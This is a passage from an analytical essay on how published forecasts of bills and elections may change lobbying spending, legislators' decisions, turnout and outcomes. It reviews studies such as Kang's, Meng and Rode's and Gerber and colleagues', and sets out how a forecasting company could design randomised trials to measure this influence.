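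A legislator who likes three bills but has the staff to work on only one has a good reason to choose the one most likely to pass. Undecided members may also take their cue from colleagues. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (Jacoby, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) models the 2009 House vote on the Waxman–Markey climate bill. In its equations, undecided members join a side faster when that side already has more members, and the simulated result came within 5% of the real one. The model contains no forecasts, but a published forecast could similarly draw undecided members to the side it predicts will win, if they treat it as a guide to how their colleagues will vote.

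Leaders may matter most, because most proposals never get a vote. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the 2007–2008 Congress and found that over 70% never reached the floor of either chamber. Hall and Deardorff note that majority-party leaders can speed up, delay or kill a bill with relatively little effort.

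A leader's decision could also feed back into the forecast for the Prove It Act, which was 38% for getting a House vote, 97% for winning it and about 10% for becoming law. Suppose House leaders see only the 10%, decide that the bill isn't worth floor time, and thereby cut its chance of a vote from 38% to 10%. Its chance of becoming law falls to

0.10 × 0.97 × 0.27 ≈ 0.03,

although no member has changed her mind about it. Leaders who saw the 97% might have scheduled it. Nobody could detect this effect from voting records, because there would be no vote to record.

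Supporters can also respond to a poor forecast by moving their proposal to another bill. Kang describes an energy bill that failed in the same Congress but whose solar tax credit still became law as part of the financial industry bailout. Of the 440 failed bills in her data, 87 contained policies that were later enacted. A client who cares about the tax credit needs a forecast for the credit itself, because a modeller who follows only the first bill will record a defeat even though the credit became law.

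### When a campaign is worth the money

Suppose a client would gain $10 million if a bill passed, and a campaign costing $500,000 would multiply the odds of passage by 1.65. Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a bill at 50% has odds of 1, and a bill at 4% has odds of 4/96, or about 0.042. If p is the chance without the campaign, the chance with it is

1.65p ÷ (1 + 0.65p).

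The campaign has to add at least five points to pay for itself, since 5% of $10 million is $500,000.

| Chance without campaign | Chance with campaign | Gain | Worth to client | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.4% | 2.4 points | $243,000 | −$257,000 |
| 50% | 62.3% | 12.3 points | $1,226,000 | +$726,000 |
| 96% | 97.5% | 1.5 points | $154,000 | −$346,000 |

The same campaign breaks even when the bill has about a 9% or 86% chance of passing, and is profitable anywhere in between. It is a good investment at 50%, but loses money at 4% or 96%.

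A bad forecast can mislead a client who follows this reasoning. If the bill's real chance is 50% but the forecaster gives it 4%, the client doesn't pay for a campaign, and the bill stays at 50% instead of rising to 62%. The damage is greater when several clients receive the same wrong forecast. For example, four clients might each have $10 million at stake and a campaign that multiplies the odds by 1.65, with the bill's chance at 15% if nobody campaigns. If the forecaster told them 15%, each client would find that its own campaign adds at least 7.6 points and is worth paying for. Together the four campaigns would multiply the odds by about 7.4 and raise the bill's chance to 57%. But each client would stay out if it was told 4% and considered only its own campaign, and the bill would remain at 15%.

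The bill would then have an 85% chance of failing, so the forecaster would probably seem to have been right. The clients are also unlikely to get a second chance. Of the 493 policies in Kang's data that failed, only two became law in the following four years.

Opponents can do the same calculation in reverse. If a campaign against the bill divides the odds by 1.65 and the opponent would lose $10 million from passage, it is profitable between about 14% and 91%. The two ranges overlap but aren't identical, so the forecast determines which side turns up. Take a bill whose chance is 50% if neither side campaigns or both do, and suppose that each side believes the forecast and ignores the other:

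| Forecast released | Who campaigns | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Nobody | 50% |
| 12% | Supporter | 62% |
| 50% | Both | 50% |
| 88% | Opponent | 38% |
| 96% | Nobody | 50% |

This response function is less regular than those of Bills A and B. Raising the forecast from 4% to 12% helps the bill, but raising it from 50% to 88% hurts it. A mistaken forecast of 4% does no harm if both sides read it, because both save their money. If only the supporter subscribes and the opponent campaigns anyway, the same mistake leaves the bill at 38%. A modeller therefore needs to know which side the forecast reached as well as how wrong it was.

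The calculation also requires the bill's chance of passing without the client's campaign. Commercial forecasts are based on past bills that people lobbied on, so a client who adds the campaign's effect to such a forecast may count some lobbying twice.

A low forecast also doesn't always mean that a client should stay out. OBrien (2024), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, recommends estimating a bill's chances before allocating resources, but warns that a priority issue with a small chance of success will often need money and time anyway. If passage is worth at least about $21 million to the client, a 2.4-point gain in the chance of passage is enough to cover the $500,000.

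### Winning over waverers or helping allies

So far we have treated the campaign as a sum of money with a fixed effect. Political scientists disagree about what lobbyists do with the money, and their theories predict different reactions to a forecast.

Some theories treat lobbying as buying votes. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) models lobbyists who can pay each legislator a different amount. They pay the most to legislators slightly opposed to the change, because strong supporters don't need persuading and strong opponents cost too much. On this view, a forecast of a close vote attracts money because a few marginal votes could decide the result.

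Groseclose and Snyder showed in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) that buying more than a bare majority can cost a bill's supporters less if the losing side always gets a last chance to buy votes back. Suppose nine legislators don't care about a bill and an opponent is willing to spend $100,000 to stop it. If the supporter buys five votes, the opponent needs to recover only one, so the supporter must pay each of the five $100,000, or $500,000 in all. If the supporter buys seven, the opponent needs to recover three and can offer each only about $33,000, which the supporter can match for about $233,000 in all. Buying all nine costs $180,000. Banks later found in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000) that one of the conditions Groseclose and Snyder gave for a bare majority was incorrect, but the reason for buying extra votes still holds.

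A supporter in this position may keep spending to protect the lead even when the forecast rises to 70%, especially if she knows her opponent has read the same forecast and has time to respond.

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain with vote-buying theories. Hall and Deardorff argue that most lobbying is a subsidy. Legislators have too little time and staff to pursue everything they care about, so lobbyists give their allies research, draft amendments, speeches and political intelligence. The subsidy works like a matching grant, because the legislator has to contribute some of her own staff's time to use it.

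In this theory, a lower forecast can increase lobbying. Hall and Deardorff suggest that if a proposal becomes less likely to advance, a group devoted to that single issue may compensate by helping its allies more. The allies care about many issues and may move their effort to a more promising one, so the group has to provide a larger subsidy to get the same amount of work from them. A modeller who saw a client's spending rise after a low forecast could easily conclude that the forecast had helped the bill, even though the extra money only replaced effort that legislators had withdrawn.

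Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to pursue undecided legislators when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt, but they think all three rarely hold at once. The likelihood of a vote and the doubt about its result correspond closely to PolicyNote's two scores. A bill with an 80% chance of getting a vote and a 50% chance of passing if it gets one is a good candidate for lobbying undecided legislators. If the chance of a vote is only 5%, a lobbyist might do better to help the sponsor get the bill out of committee. A forecast could thus change how a client spends its money without changing the total.

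Lobbyists probably target both allies and marginal legislators. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2019) summarises a growing consensus that they do. If so, to trace a forecast's influence, the modeller needs to know whom each client lobbied and at what stage of the bill, as well as how much the client spent.

### How much lobbying changes the odds

The largest published effect on a single bill in this literature is for Waxman–Markey, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. It passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated that lobbying lowered its chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to UC Santa Barbara.

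Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, since a company's public statements may not be reliable. At the time, people could bet on the bill in a prediction market, and the price of a bet served as an estimate of the bill's chance of passing. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, the two economists checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when that chance went up. Suppose a ten-point rise in the market's estimate makes a company's shares fall by 0.2%. A rise from no chance to certainty would be ten times as large, so the bill would cost the company about 2% of its value.

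They then compared these gains and losses with the companies' spending on the bill, as reported in official lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, but the relationship differed between expected winners and losers. Meng and Rode interpreted this difference using a game-theory model of a lobbying contest and concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the expected winners outspent the losers. The economists suggested to Carbon Brief that the losers may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but they lacked the data to say which (Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*).

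Lowering a bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42% divides its odds by about 1.7, close to the effect of the hypothetical $500,000 campaign. But that drop was the net effect of all the lobbying on a bill that attracted about 14% of recorded lobbying spending at the time. A client should be very sceptical that its own $500,000 would do as much.

Kang found far smaller effects across the 538 energy policies. Lobbying reports list what a group worked on and its total spending, but not its spending on each policy, so Kang built a model to estimate it. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) choose which policies to lobby on and keep spending until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. She adjusted the model until it matched the coalitions' total spending, the policies they lobbied on and the policies that passed.

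On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. Even under the most favourable conditions, a single coalition that spent $3 million supporting a policy would raise its chance by only 0.05 points. Spending the same amount opposing it would lower its chance by about 1.2 points, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

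Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137% to 152%, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition. In the best case for a supporter, $66,000 of lobbying adds 0.017 percentage points to a policy's chance of passing. That gain is too small to notice in a forecast, but it is worth $85,000 on a $500 million policy. It would be worth $1,700 to the client with $10 million at stake.

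The two studies may both be right, since Waxman–Markey was an extraordinary bill and most of Kang's policies were obscure. But both rely heavily on models, and an assumption in Kang's would reverse the result of the earlier allocation arithmetic. In her equation, support adds the most when a policy's initial chance is lowest. If a campaign adds 12 points to the chance of a bill that starts at 50%, as before, it would add about 24 points at 4% and only one point at 96%. A mistaken forecast of 4% would then attract supporters' money instead of driving it away.

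Kang notes that the pattern fits interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues, who found supporters active on proposals with little chance of passing while opponents saw no need to respond. But she chose the equation before fitting the model, and explains that she could not identify its shape from her data without such assumptions. When she tried another equation, the opponents' advantage disappeared. Multiplying the odds seems more realistic for a lopsided floor vote, because a campaign would have to change many votes to reverse the result. Kang's version may suit a bill that is failing only because nobody has noticed it. Someone building an adviser should calculate the effect both ways before telling a client that a bill with little chance isn't worth backing.

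### Can anyone measure the effect of lobbying?

Animal Ask, a research group in the animal advocacy movement, doubts that campaigners can learn from published research how much difference lobbying makes. It wanted to know how much more likely a policy is to succeed with a given lobbying effort than without it, which is the number needed for the allocation arithmetic. Its systematic review found 16 studies that estimated how often lobbying campaigns succeed. The estimates in the 14 observational studies clustered around 50%. Animal Ask suspects this is because most issues have lobbyists on both sides, so each outcome counts as one success and one failure. In that case, the success rate would be about 50% even if lobbying had no effect.

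Groups choose to lobby where they expect to succeed, so a simple comparison of policies with more and less lobbying can be misleading. In Kang's data, policies became law 22.9% of the time when all four coalitions lobbied on them and 0.6% of the time when at least one stayed out. That gap of 22 points may exist because the coalitions concentrated on policies that were already advancing. Kang's estimate of the average effect of lobbying, which allows for that choice, is several hundred times smaller than the gap.

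Only two of the 16 studies were experiments, and only one of those had a control group. In that experiment, by Daniel Bergan, an anti-smoking coalition sent emails to 72 state legislators in New Hampshire and none to another 71. On the vote to pass a smoke-free workplace bill, 50% of the first group and 42% of the second voted in favour. A raw gap of eight points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance, and nobody had repeated the experiment when Animal Ask did its review. The experiment also measured the effect on individual votes, and eight extra votes in a hundred would decide a close contest but would not change the outcome for a bill that was going to lose by thirty.

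Animal Ask advises against using published estimates to model the effects of lobbying, and prefers the judgement of experts or of forecasters with good records. This seems too strict, because the review covered success rates for individual campaigns, whereas Meng and Rode, and separately Kang, estimated the combined effect of lobbying on a policy and tried to account for why each side lobbied. Their estimates still give a useful idea of scale, though a client couldn't responsibly use either one as the effect of its next campaign.

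### From the forecast to the budget

Researchers have studied how lobbying affects outcomes, with widely different results. The claim that forecasts change lobbying rests mainly on vendors' advice and theory. Stowe and OBrien both tell readers to consider a bill's chances when allocating resources, but neither gives figures on what clients spent before and after seeing a forecast.

There is indirect evidence that groups respond to their prospects. De Figueiredo and Cameron studied lobbying in 38 US states, some of which write a budget only every second year. Lobbying spending was 23% higher in budget years. They attribute this to budgets reopening almost every area of policy, which gives groups a chance to win new benefits and puts existing ones at risk. They also found support for a model in which groups spend more when the legislature is hostile to them. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's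 prediction that a worse outlook can lead to more lobbying. But everyone knows when a budget year is coming, while a forecast can change a client's plans only if it differs from what the client already believed, and experienced lobbyists may have better information than the model uses.

Even a client who always follows forecasts may have little effect on the result. Suppose a forecaster ignores how Bill A's supporters will react and publishes a forecast of 20%. The table shows how far off she would be if their money had the effect assumed for Bill A, an effect as large as Meng and Rode's estimate, or the largest effect Kang's model allows for $3 million in support.

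| Effect of the money | True chance after publishing 20% | Error | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points (Bill A) | 30% | 10 points | 40% |
| 13 points (Meng and Rode) | 22.6% | 2.6 points | 23% |
| 0.05 points (Kang) | 20.01% | 0.01 points | 20.01% |

Bill A is thus an extreme case. A forecaster could ignore an error of 0.01 points, and could hardly detect one of 2.6 points in the record of a single legislature. The effect could be larger if many clients on the same side read the same forecast, or if the campaign came just before a close vote.

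These estimates also leave out much of what happens before a vote. Kang took the list of introduced policies as given, and warns that lobbyists may keep other ideas from being introduced. Neither study looked at how leaders or sponsors react to a forecast. A forecast that persuades a committee chair to drop an ordinary bill could do far more damage than one that persuades a client to save $500,000.

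## Measuring whether a published forecast changes the result

The best evidence on how people react to political forecasts comes from elections. An election has thousands or millions of voters, official records show which of them voted, and researchers can choose at random who sees a forecast. Random selection matters because the same causes affect both forecasts and results. For example, a popular bill gets a high forecast and also passes more often, even if nobody reads the forecast. When people are chosen at random to see a forecast, those who see it and those who don't should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the forecast.

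A single upset is weak evidence that a forecast changed the result. In August 2026, the overwhelming favourite in the prediction markets lost Wisconsin's Democratic primary (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Her supporters may have stayed home because the odds made her look safe. But even a candidate with a 90% chance of winning loses one time in ten, and nobody can rerun the primary without the published odds to see whether she would have won.

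### What people believe after reading a forecast

Forecasters can use the same polls to predict a candidate's share of the vote or her chance of winning. Suppose she is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two points either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, she has about an 84% chance of winning. That sounds like a rout, even though the expected vote is close.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested how people interpret the two formats. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. Some participants saw that candidate's expected vote share, which ranged from 45% to 55%. Others saw the equivalent chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and the rest saw both. The table gives the average answers at the top of the range.

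| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people stated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Both rows describe the same polls, but seeing the probability led people to mistakenly expect a landslide. Across the whole experiment, those people were also about 7% more certain of who would win. They still put the candidate's chance at 70% just after reading that it was 87%, so they were not simply overconfident. Seeing the vote share led people to underestimate how safe the lead was.

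Some readers confused the probability of winning with the vote share. Westwood and colleagues found that 8.6% of people who saw only a probability (rounded to "one in ten" in their summary) expected a vote share within a point of it, as if an 87% chance of winning meant 87% of the votes. Only 2.1% of people who saw both the probability and the projected vote share did so. An adviser forecasting a floor vote could likewise give the expected count next to the probability.

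Graphics matter as well. *Swaying the Public?*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, tested forecast designs during the 2022 elections for state governor. The study recruited 1,327 people, of whom 1,020 went on to view a live forecast for their own state in one of four randomly assigned designs. One design showed the possible results as a pile of 100 dots, and another as a pair of shaded bars. In one comparison, people who saw the bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the dots. Everyone at that stage saw a forecast, so the trial did not measure how they would have felt without one, and it is easier to raise people's intention to vote than to get them to vote. But if the design alone can change reactions, the response function g(p) depends on the forecast's presentation as well as its number, and a forecast that is self-consistent in one design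 may be wrong in another.

### Does it keep people at home?

Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula. A person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing her duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. A forecast can change P. If one side looks certain to win, P is close to zero, and she votes only if her sense of duty outweighs the trouble.

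Westwood and colleagues built a game around this trade-off. They gave each of 1,171 people $15 and put them on one of two teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1, and players understood that it improved their team's chances. A player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random.

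Players voted less often as the odds moved away from even. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower at 70:30 than at 50:50 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and 6.9 points lower at 90:10 (3.6 to 10.2). Projected vote shares had no detectable effect, but the estimated effect of each point was similar, at 0.13 for vote share and 0.17 for the probability. The vote-share estimate was much less certain because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

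This game is very different from an election. The players had no attachment to their teams, no sense of civic duty towards them, and no neighbours or campaign workers urging them to vote. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that the game doesn't measure real voting and that field experiments would be more realistic. In their own survey experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. They reply that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, which is why they charged players to vote in the game.

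A forecast can lower turnout without changing the winner. Suppose 52% of the electorate supports one candidate and 48% the other, and 60% of each group would normally vote. If a 90:10 forecast lowers turnout among the favourite's supporters by 6.9 percentage points and doesn't affect the other side, she loses by two points instead of winning by four. If it lowers turnout equally on both sides, she still wins by four. In the game, players reacted about equally whether their team was likely to win or lose.

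Whether forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 depends on who saw them. Westwood and colleagues found that the audience for forecasting websites leaned left, and that over 30% of Democrats expected a comfortable win. It is therefore plausible that forecasts affected Clinton's supporters more than Trump's, but the evidence comes from surveys and web traffic, and people who read forecasts may differ from others in many ways.

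Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, ran an experiment during the 2010 elections for governor. They assigned over 16,000 registered voters in 13 states to three groups. They offered one group a real poll showing a close race, another a real poll showing a clear lead, and the third nothing. The average lead was about 2 points in the close polls and 16 in the others. About 6,700 people took the survey that contained the polls.

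The polls changed participants' beliefs. People who saw a close race predicted a margin 2.8 points narrower than those who saw a clear lead, and put the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the election about 2.5 points higher. The median guess of that chance before seeing any poll was 10%, although only one of 835 contested races for governor since 1950 had been that close. Yet the two groups voted at nearly the same rate. According to official records, 71.9% of those who saw a close race voted, compared with 72.1% of those who saw a clear lead.

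A sample of that size could miss a small effect, so Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 1.38 million voters in seven states. They mailed postcards to about 125,000 of them and used the rest as a comparison group. Turnout was 53.8% among people whose postcard showed a close poll and 53.5% among those whose postcard showed a wider lead. With 95% confidence, the close poll raised turnout by no more than 0.8 points compared with the poll showing a wider lead.

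That limit is tight, but an extra 0.8 points on a turnout of 54% is about 1.5% of the votes cast. If all of those votes went to one side, they could decide an election as close as those in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2016, each of which Clinton lost by less than one point. The limit also applies to the effect of mailing a postcard, which is different from the effect of reading one. Gerber and colleagues measured beliefs only in 2010, so the share of 2014 recipients who took in the poll is unknown. If only a quarter did, the limit for those readers would be 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 points, close to the effect of 70:30 odds in the game. Westwood and colleagues cite other research in which close polls raised turnout among people who heard them by telephone but had no effect by postcard.

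The largest effect comes from France. Voters in some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out, until a reform changed the timetable. In a 2015 study, Rebecca Morton and colleagues used the reform as a natural experiment, meaning an event that divides people into comparable groups without a researcher assigning them. According to Westwood and colleagues' account of the study, knowing the exit poll results lowered turnout by 12 percentage points.

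An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, which could explain part of the gap between 12 points and almost nothing. Another difference, which seems more important for lobbying, is that in France the news reached everyone in a territory at once, including party workers, journalists and people's friends, all of whom could have stopped urging others to vote. Gerber and colleagues raise this possibility. Their postcards reached so few voters in each state that no campaign had a reason to change its plans. The researchers conclude from both experiments that voters' own perceptions explain at most 13% of the known tendency for turnout to be higher in close elections. The rest may arise because campaigns work harder and other people take more interest when a race is close.

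Opposite reactions to a forecast may also cancel out. Yang and colleagues asked people in writing how the forecast affected their wish to take part. Of 1,059 answers, 100 mentioned that a likely win could discourage voting and 74 that it could encourage it. For a likely loss, 61 mentioned that it could discourage voting and 92 that it could encourage it. An experiment that reports only the average effect on turnout would show little effect here, even if the forecast had influenced many people.

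### Votes, money and trust in the count

A forecast can also influence how people vote. Gerber and colleagues describe a small experiment from 1994 in which Ansolabehere and Iyengar showed about 400 voters one of two polls. The poll people saw affected which candidate they preferred but not whether they intended to vote. Morton's French study also found bandwagon voting.

Prediction markets may have a similar influence. Lee (2026) reports in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* that a survey supported by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that market odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable. Yoon (2026) adds in *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* that this happened even though voters were deeply sceptical of the markets. A changed view of electability may not change a vote. It probably matters most in a primary, where a voter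 can leave her favourite for a similar candidate who seems more likely to win in November. Someone might try to exploit this by manipulating prices, though Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* cautions that manipulation isn't easy and may not move enough voters to decide an election.

Voters who haven't seen any odds are becoming harder to find. By August 2026, traders had bet on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election that year, according to ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). Two years earlier, the two largest markets had covered 9% and 16% of races. CNN, CNBC and Fox now have agreements to carry market odds. A researcher who shows odds to half of a sample today is therefore testing the effect of seeing them one more time.

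Money matters more than turnout for legislation, since the public doesn't vote on bills, but the evidence on donations is limited. Yang and colleagues found that people who saw the shaded bars were slightly more willing (0.35 points on a seven-point scale) to contribute to a campaign than people who saw an animated design. Participants only stated their intentions and didn't have to pay.

A forecast may matter most when it reaches one powerful person. Westwood and colleagues note that James Comey, the FBI director during the 2016 election, later said he had been certain Clinton would win. That certainty contributed to his decision to tell Congress, shortly before the vote, that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. His certainty may not have come from a published forecast, but an experiment on voters could never detect an effect like this one. Much the same is true when a committee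 chair drops a bill because its chances look poor.

Forecasts can also affect whether people accept a result, and could do so without changing any votes. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) describes how paid influencers spread rumours that the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles was rigged, citing as proof market odds that differed from the final count. More than a third of likely voters told a network of election officials that a result contradicting the market odds would lower their trust in the election. People may not react as they say they would, but Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024) had already noted that unexpected results seem to make people doubt an election's integrity.

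### Designing a trial for bill forecasts

A company that sells bill forecasts could measure their influence by randomly choosing which ones to release immediately and which to delay.

1. Produce and store a forecast for every bill in the trial, including those whose forecasts clients will receive late.
2. Ask each client how likely it thinks each bill is to pass and how much it plans to spend on it.
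3. Sort the bills into similar groups by chamber, stage and forecast, then choose at random within each group which forecasts to release.
4. Log who opens each forecast and when, and ask whether the client has seen a rival product or market odds.
5. Ask the same questions again after the client's next budget decision, and record what it actually spends.
6. Follow every bill to the end of the Congress, noting hearings, committee votes, floor votes and enactment.

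The company should compare bills by the group it assigned them to, even if some clients never opened their forecasts. Clients who open a forecast are probably more interested in the bill, so comparing them with everyone else would bring back the problem randomisation was meant to solve. Records are also more reliable than people's recollections. In Gerber and colleagues' 2010 experiment, 84% of people said afterwards that they had voted, but official records showed that only 72% had.

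The delay has to last beyond the decision that the forecast might influence. If clients set their budgets in January, releasing half the forecasts in February and the rest in March would not measure any effect on budgets. Clients in the delayed group do eventually see the forecast, so the trial measures the effect of having it before the decision.

A forecaster could learn the slope of the response function faster by publishing different numbers for similar bills, such as 20% for some and 60% for others. But she would be giving clients numbers she doesn't believe. In the summer of 2026 a website released three invented polls, including one of the Los Angeles mayor's race, and called them a "short-term social experiment". The mayor, Karen Bass, shared the one that showed her ahead before the Los Angeles Times exposed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yang and colleagues considered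 a milder version for future studies, which would nudge a forecast near 50% to the other side of 50% for half the participants, and asked whether it would be ethical.

Gerber and colleagues avoided outright falsehood by using real polls that disagreed. A forecasting company could similarly build two models with equally good records and randomly choose which model's estimate each client sees. This still hides the disagreement from the client, who might want to know about it. Delaying a client's forecast is easier to defend, particularly if the client agrees to it in advance in return for a lower price.

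### How many bills it takes

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of bills needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the results, and the last part means that halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of bills. In the data that Nay used for his model of Congress, 3.6% of bills became law. To detect a rise to 4.6%, the company would need

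7.85 × (0.0347 + 0.0439) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,200

bills in each group, or 12,400 altogether. Nay's data contain just under 10,000 bills per Congress, so a trial covering every bill in a two-year Congress would still be too small.

A one-point rise is also a lot to expect. The hypothetical $500,000 campaign multiplies a bill's odds by 1.65, which would raise a 3.6% chance of enactment to about 5.8%. To raise the average enactment rate by one point, the forecasts would have to prompt such a campaign for nearly half of all bills. The table shows how the required number changes with the outcome and the size of the effect.

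| Outcome | Without forecast | With forecast | Bills in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays for a campaign | 20% | 30% | 290 |
| Floor vote or passage in first chamber, average state | 41% | 46% | 1,540 |
| Enactment by Congress | 3.6% | 4.6% | 6,200 |
| Enactment by Congress, Kang's average effect of lobbying | 3.6% | 3.65% | 2.2 million |
| Passage of bills like Bill A, forecast 40% | 20% | 40% | 79 |
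| Passage of bills like Bill B, forecast 40% | 60% | 40% | 95 |

At the recent rate of about 10,000 bills per Congress, a trial large enough to detect Kang's average effect would take roughly 900 years. A trial of bills like A and B would need fewer than 100 in each group, because their outcomes are uncertain and readers react strongly to their forecasts. A company should therefore concentrate on contested bills that its clients care about, though the results won't apply to the thousands of bills nobody lobbies on.

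Researchers should also decide before the trial which bills to analyse separately. Suppose a trial contains equal numbers of bills like A and B. Without forecasts, 20% of one kind and 60% of the other pass, or 40% overall. With a published forecast of 40%, both kinds pass 40% of the time. The overall difference is zero, although the forecasts changed every bill's chance of passing by 20 points. Sorting the bills by whether the subscribers are mainly supporters or opponents would reveal both effects. Analysts who sorted them after seeing the results might be tempted to keep dividing them until something looked significant.

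Adjusting for information from before the trial can slightly reduce the sample needed. Gerber and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in earlier elections, which removed much of the chance variation from the comparison. A trial on bills can adjust for the stored forecast instead. At introduction, the loss of Nay's full model was 17% lower than that of the base rate, and adjusting for forecasts of that quality would cut the required sample from 6,200 bills to about 5,100.

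Clients' decisions are a more practical outcome to measure, because a trial on a few hundred bills could be enough to detect whether forecasts change spending. The company could then multiply that effect by an estimate of how much spending changes a bill's chance of enactment. If forecasts led clients to campaign on an extra 10% of bills and each campaign added 13 percentage points (Meng and Rode's estimate for all the lobbying on Waxman–Markey), the enactment rate would rise by 1.3 points. With Kang's average of 0.05 points, it would rise by 0.005. The trial would measure only the effect of forecasts on spending, so the effect of spending on enactment would remain as uncertain as it is in the lobbying literature.

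### When money moves from one bill to another

Randomising bill by bill has another weakness, because a client's bills compete for the same money. Take a client with two bills like Bill A and enough money for one campaign. Without a forecast, it tosses a coin to pick a bill, so each has a 45% chance of passing, halfway between 20% and 70%. Suppose the trial releases an encouraging forecast for one bill and delays the other, and the client always backs the bill whose forecast it has seen.

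| | Bill with released forecast | Bill with delayed forecast | Expected number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 45% | 45% | 0.9 |
| Trial | 70% | 20% | 0.9 |

The trial would show a difference of 50 points between released and delayed bills. But the forecast raised the released bill's chance of passing by only 25 points and lowered the delayed bill's by the same amount, so on average the client's bills passed no more often than before. Statisticians call this spillover, or interference, because treating one unit affects another meant to serve as a comparison.

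Randomising by client would solve this problem. Some clients would receive the forecasts for all their bills promptly, and others would receive them all late. Money that moves from one bill to another would then stay within the same group, and the comparison in this example would correctly show no change in the number of bills passed. Gerber and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2014 by randomising households and counting everyone registered at an address as having received the postcard.

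Randomly assigning clients to receive forecasts promptly or late fails if both groups lobby on the same bill, since the bill has only one outcome. The company should instead randomise by issue, so that every client receives forecasts promptly for energy bills, for example, and late for housing bills. A bank with an interest in both could still move lobbying money between them, so the company would need to choose issues with few clients in common and record each client's total spending.

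Larger groups also make the trial less informative, because bills on the same issue tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of bills per issue and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 bills per issue and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 6,200 bills in each group become about 12,000, spread over 600 separate issues. It is doubtful that a legislature has that many issues with separate sets of lobbyists, which is another reason to start with spending as the main outcome.

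Randomising at a high enough level also captures reactions that a narrower trial would miss. A committee chair may never hear about a forecast given to only one of a bill's twenty lobbyists, but she probably will if all twenty get it. The contrast between the French exit polls and the American postcards suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

### What a forecaster can learn without a trial

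A good track record can't replace a trial. If 40% of bills pass after a 40% forecast, the bills may resemble Bill A or Bill B, or nobody may have reacted to the forecast. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing what happens after a different forecast.

| Forecast released | No reaction | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% pass | 40% pass | 40% pass |
| 50% | 40% pass | 45% pass | 35% pass |

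Poor calibration doesn't prove influence either. If 45% of bills with a 50% forecast pass, readers may be reacting as they do for Bill A, or the model's forecasts may just be five points too high.

In 2022, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang studied when past records can reveal a forecast's effect. They "predict from predictions" by training a new model on each case's features and the forecast that people saw. The model can then estimate how the outcome would change if the forecast were different but the features stayed the same.

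A forecast's effect is hard to isolate because the forecast is normally calculated from the bill's features. If every bill with a given sponsor, committee and text gets a 40% forecast, the records contain no similar bill with a 50% forecast for comparison. The three researchers describe three situations in which the effect can still be isolated. The forecasts may include some randomness, as in a trial. They may change in steps while the features vary smoothly. Or the forecasting model may depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does, so that bills with similar prospects get noticeably different forecasts.

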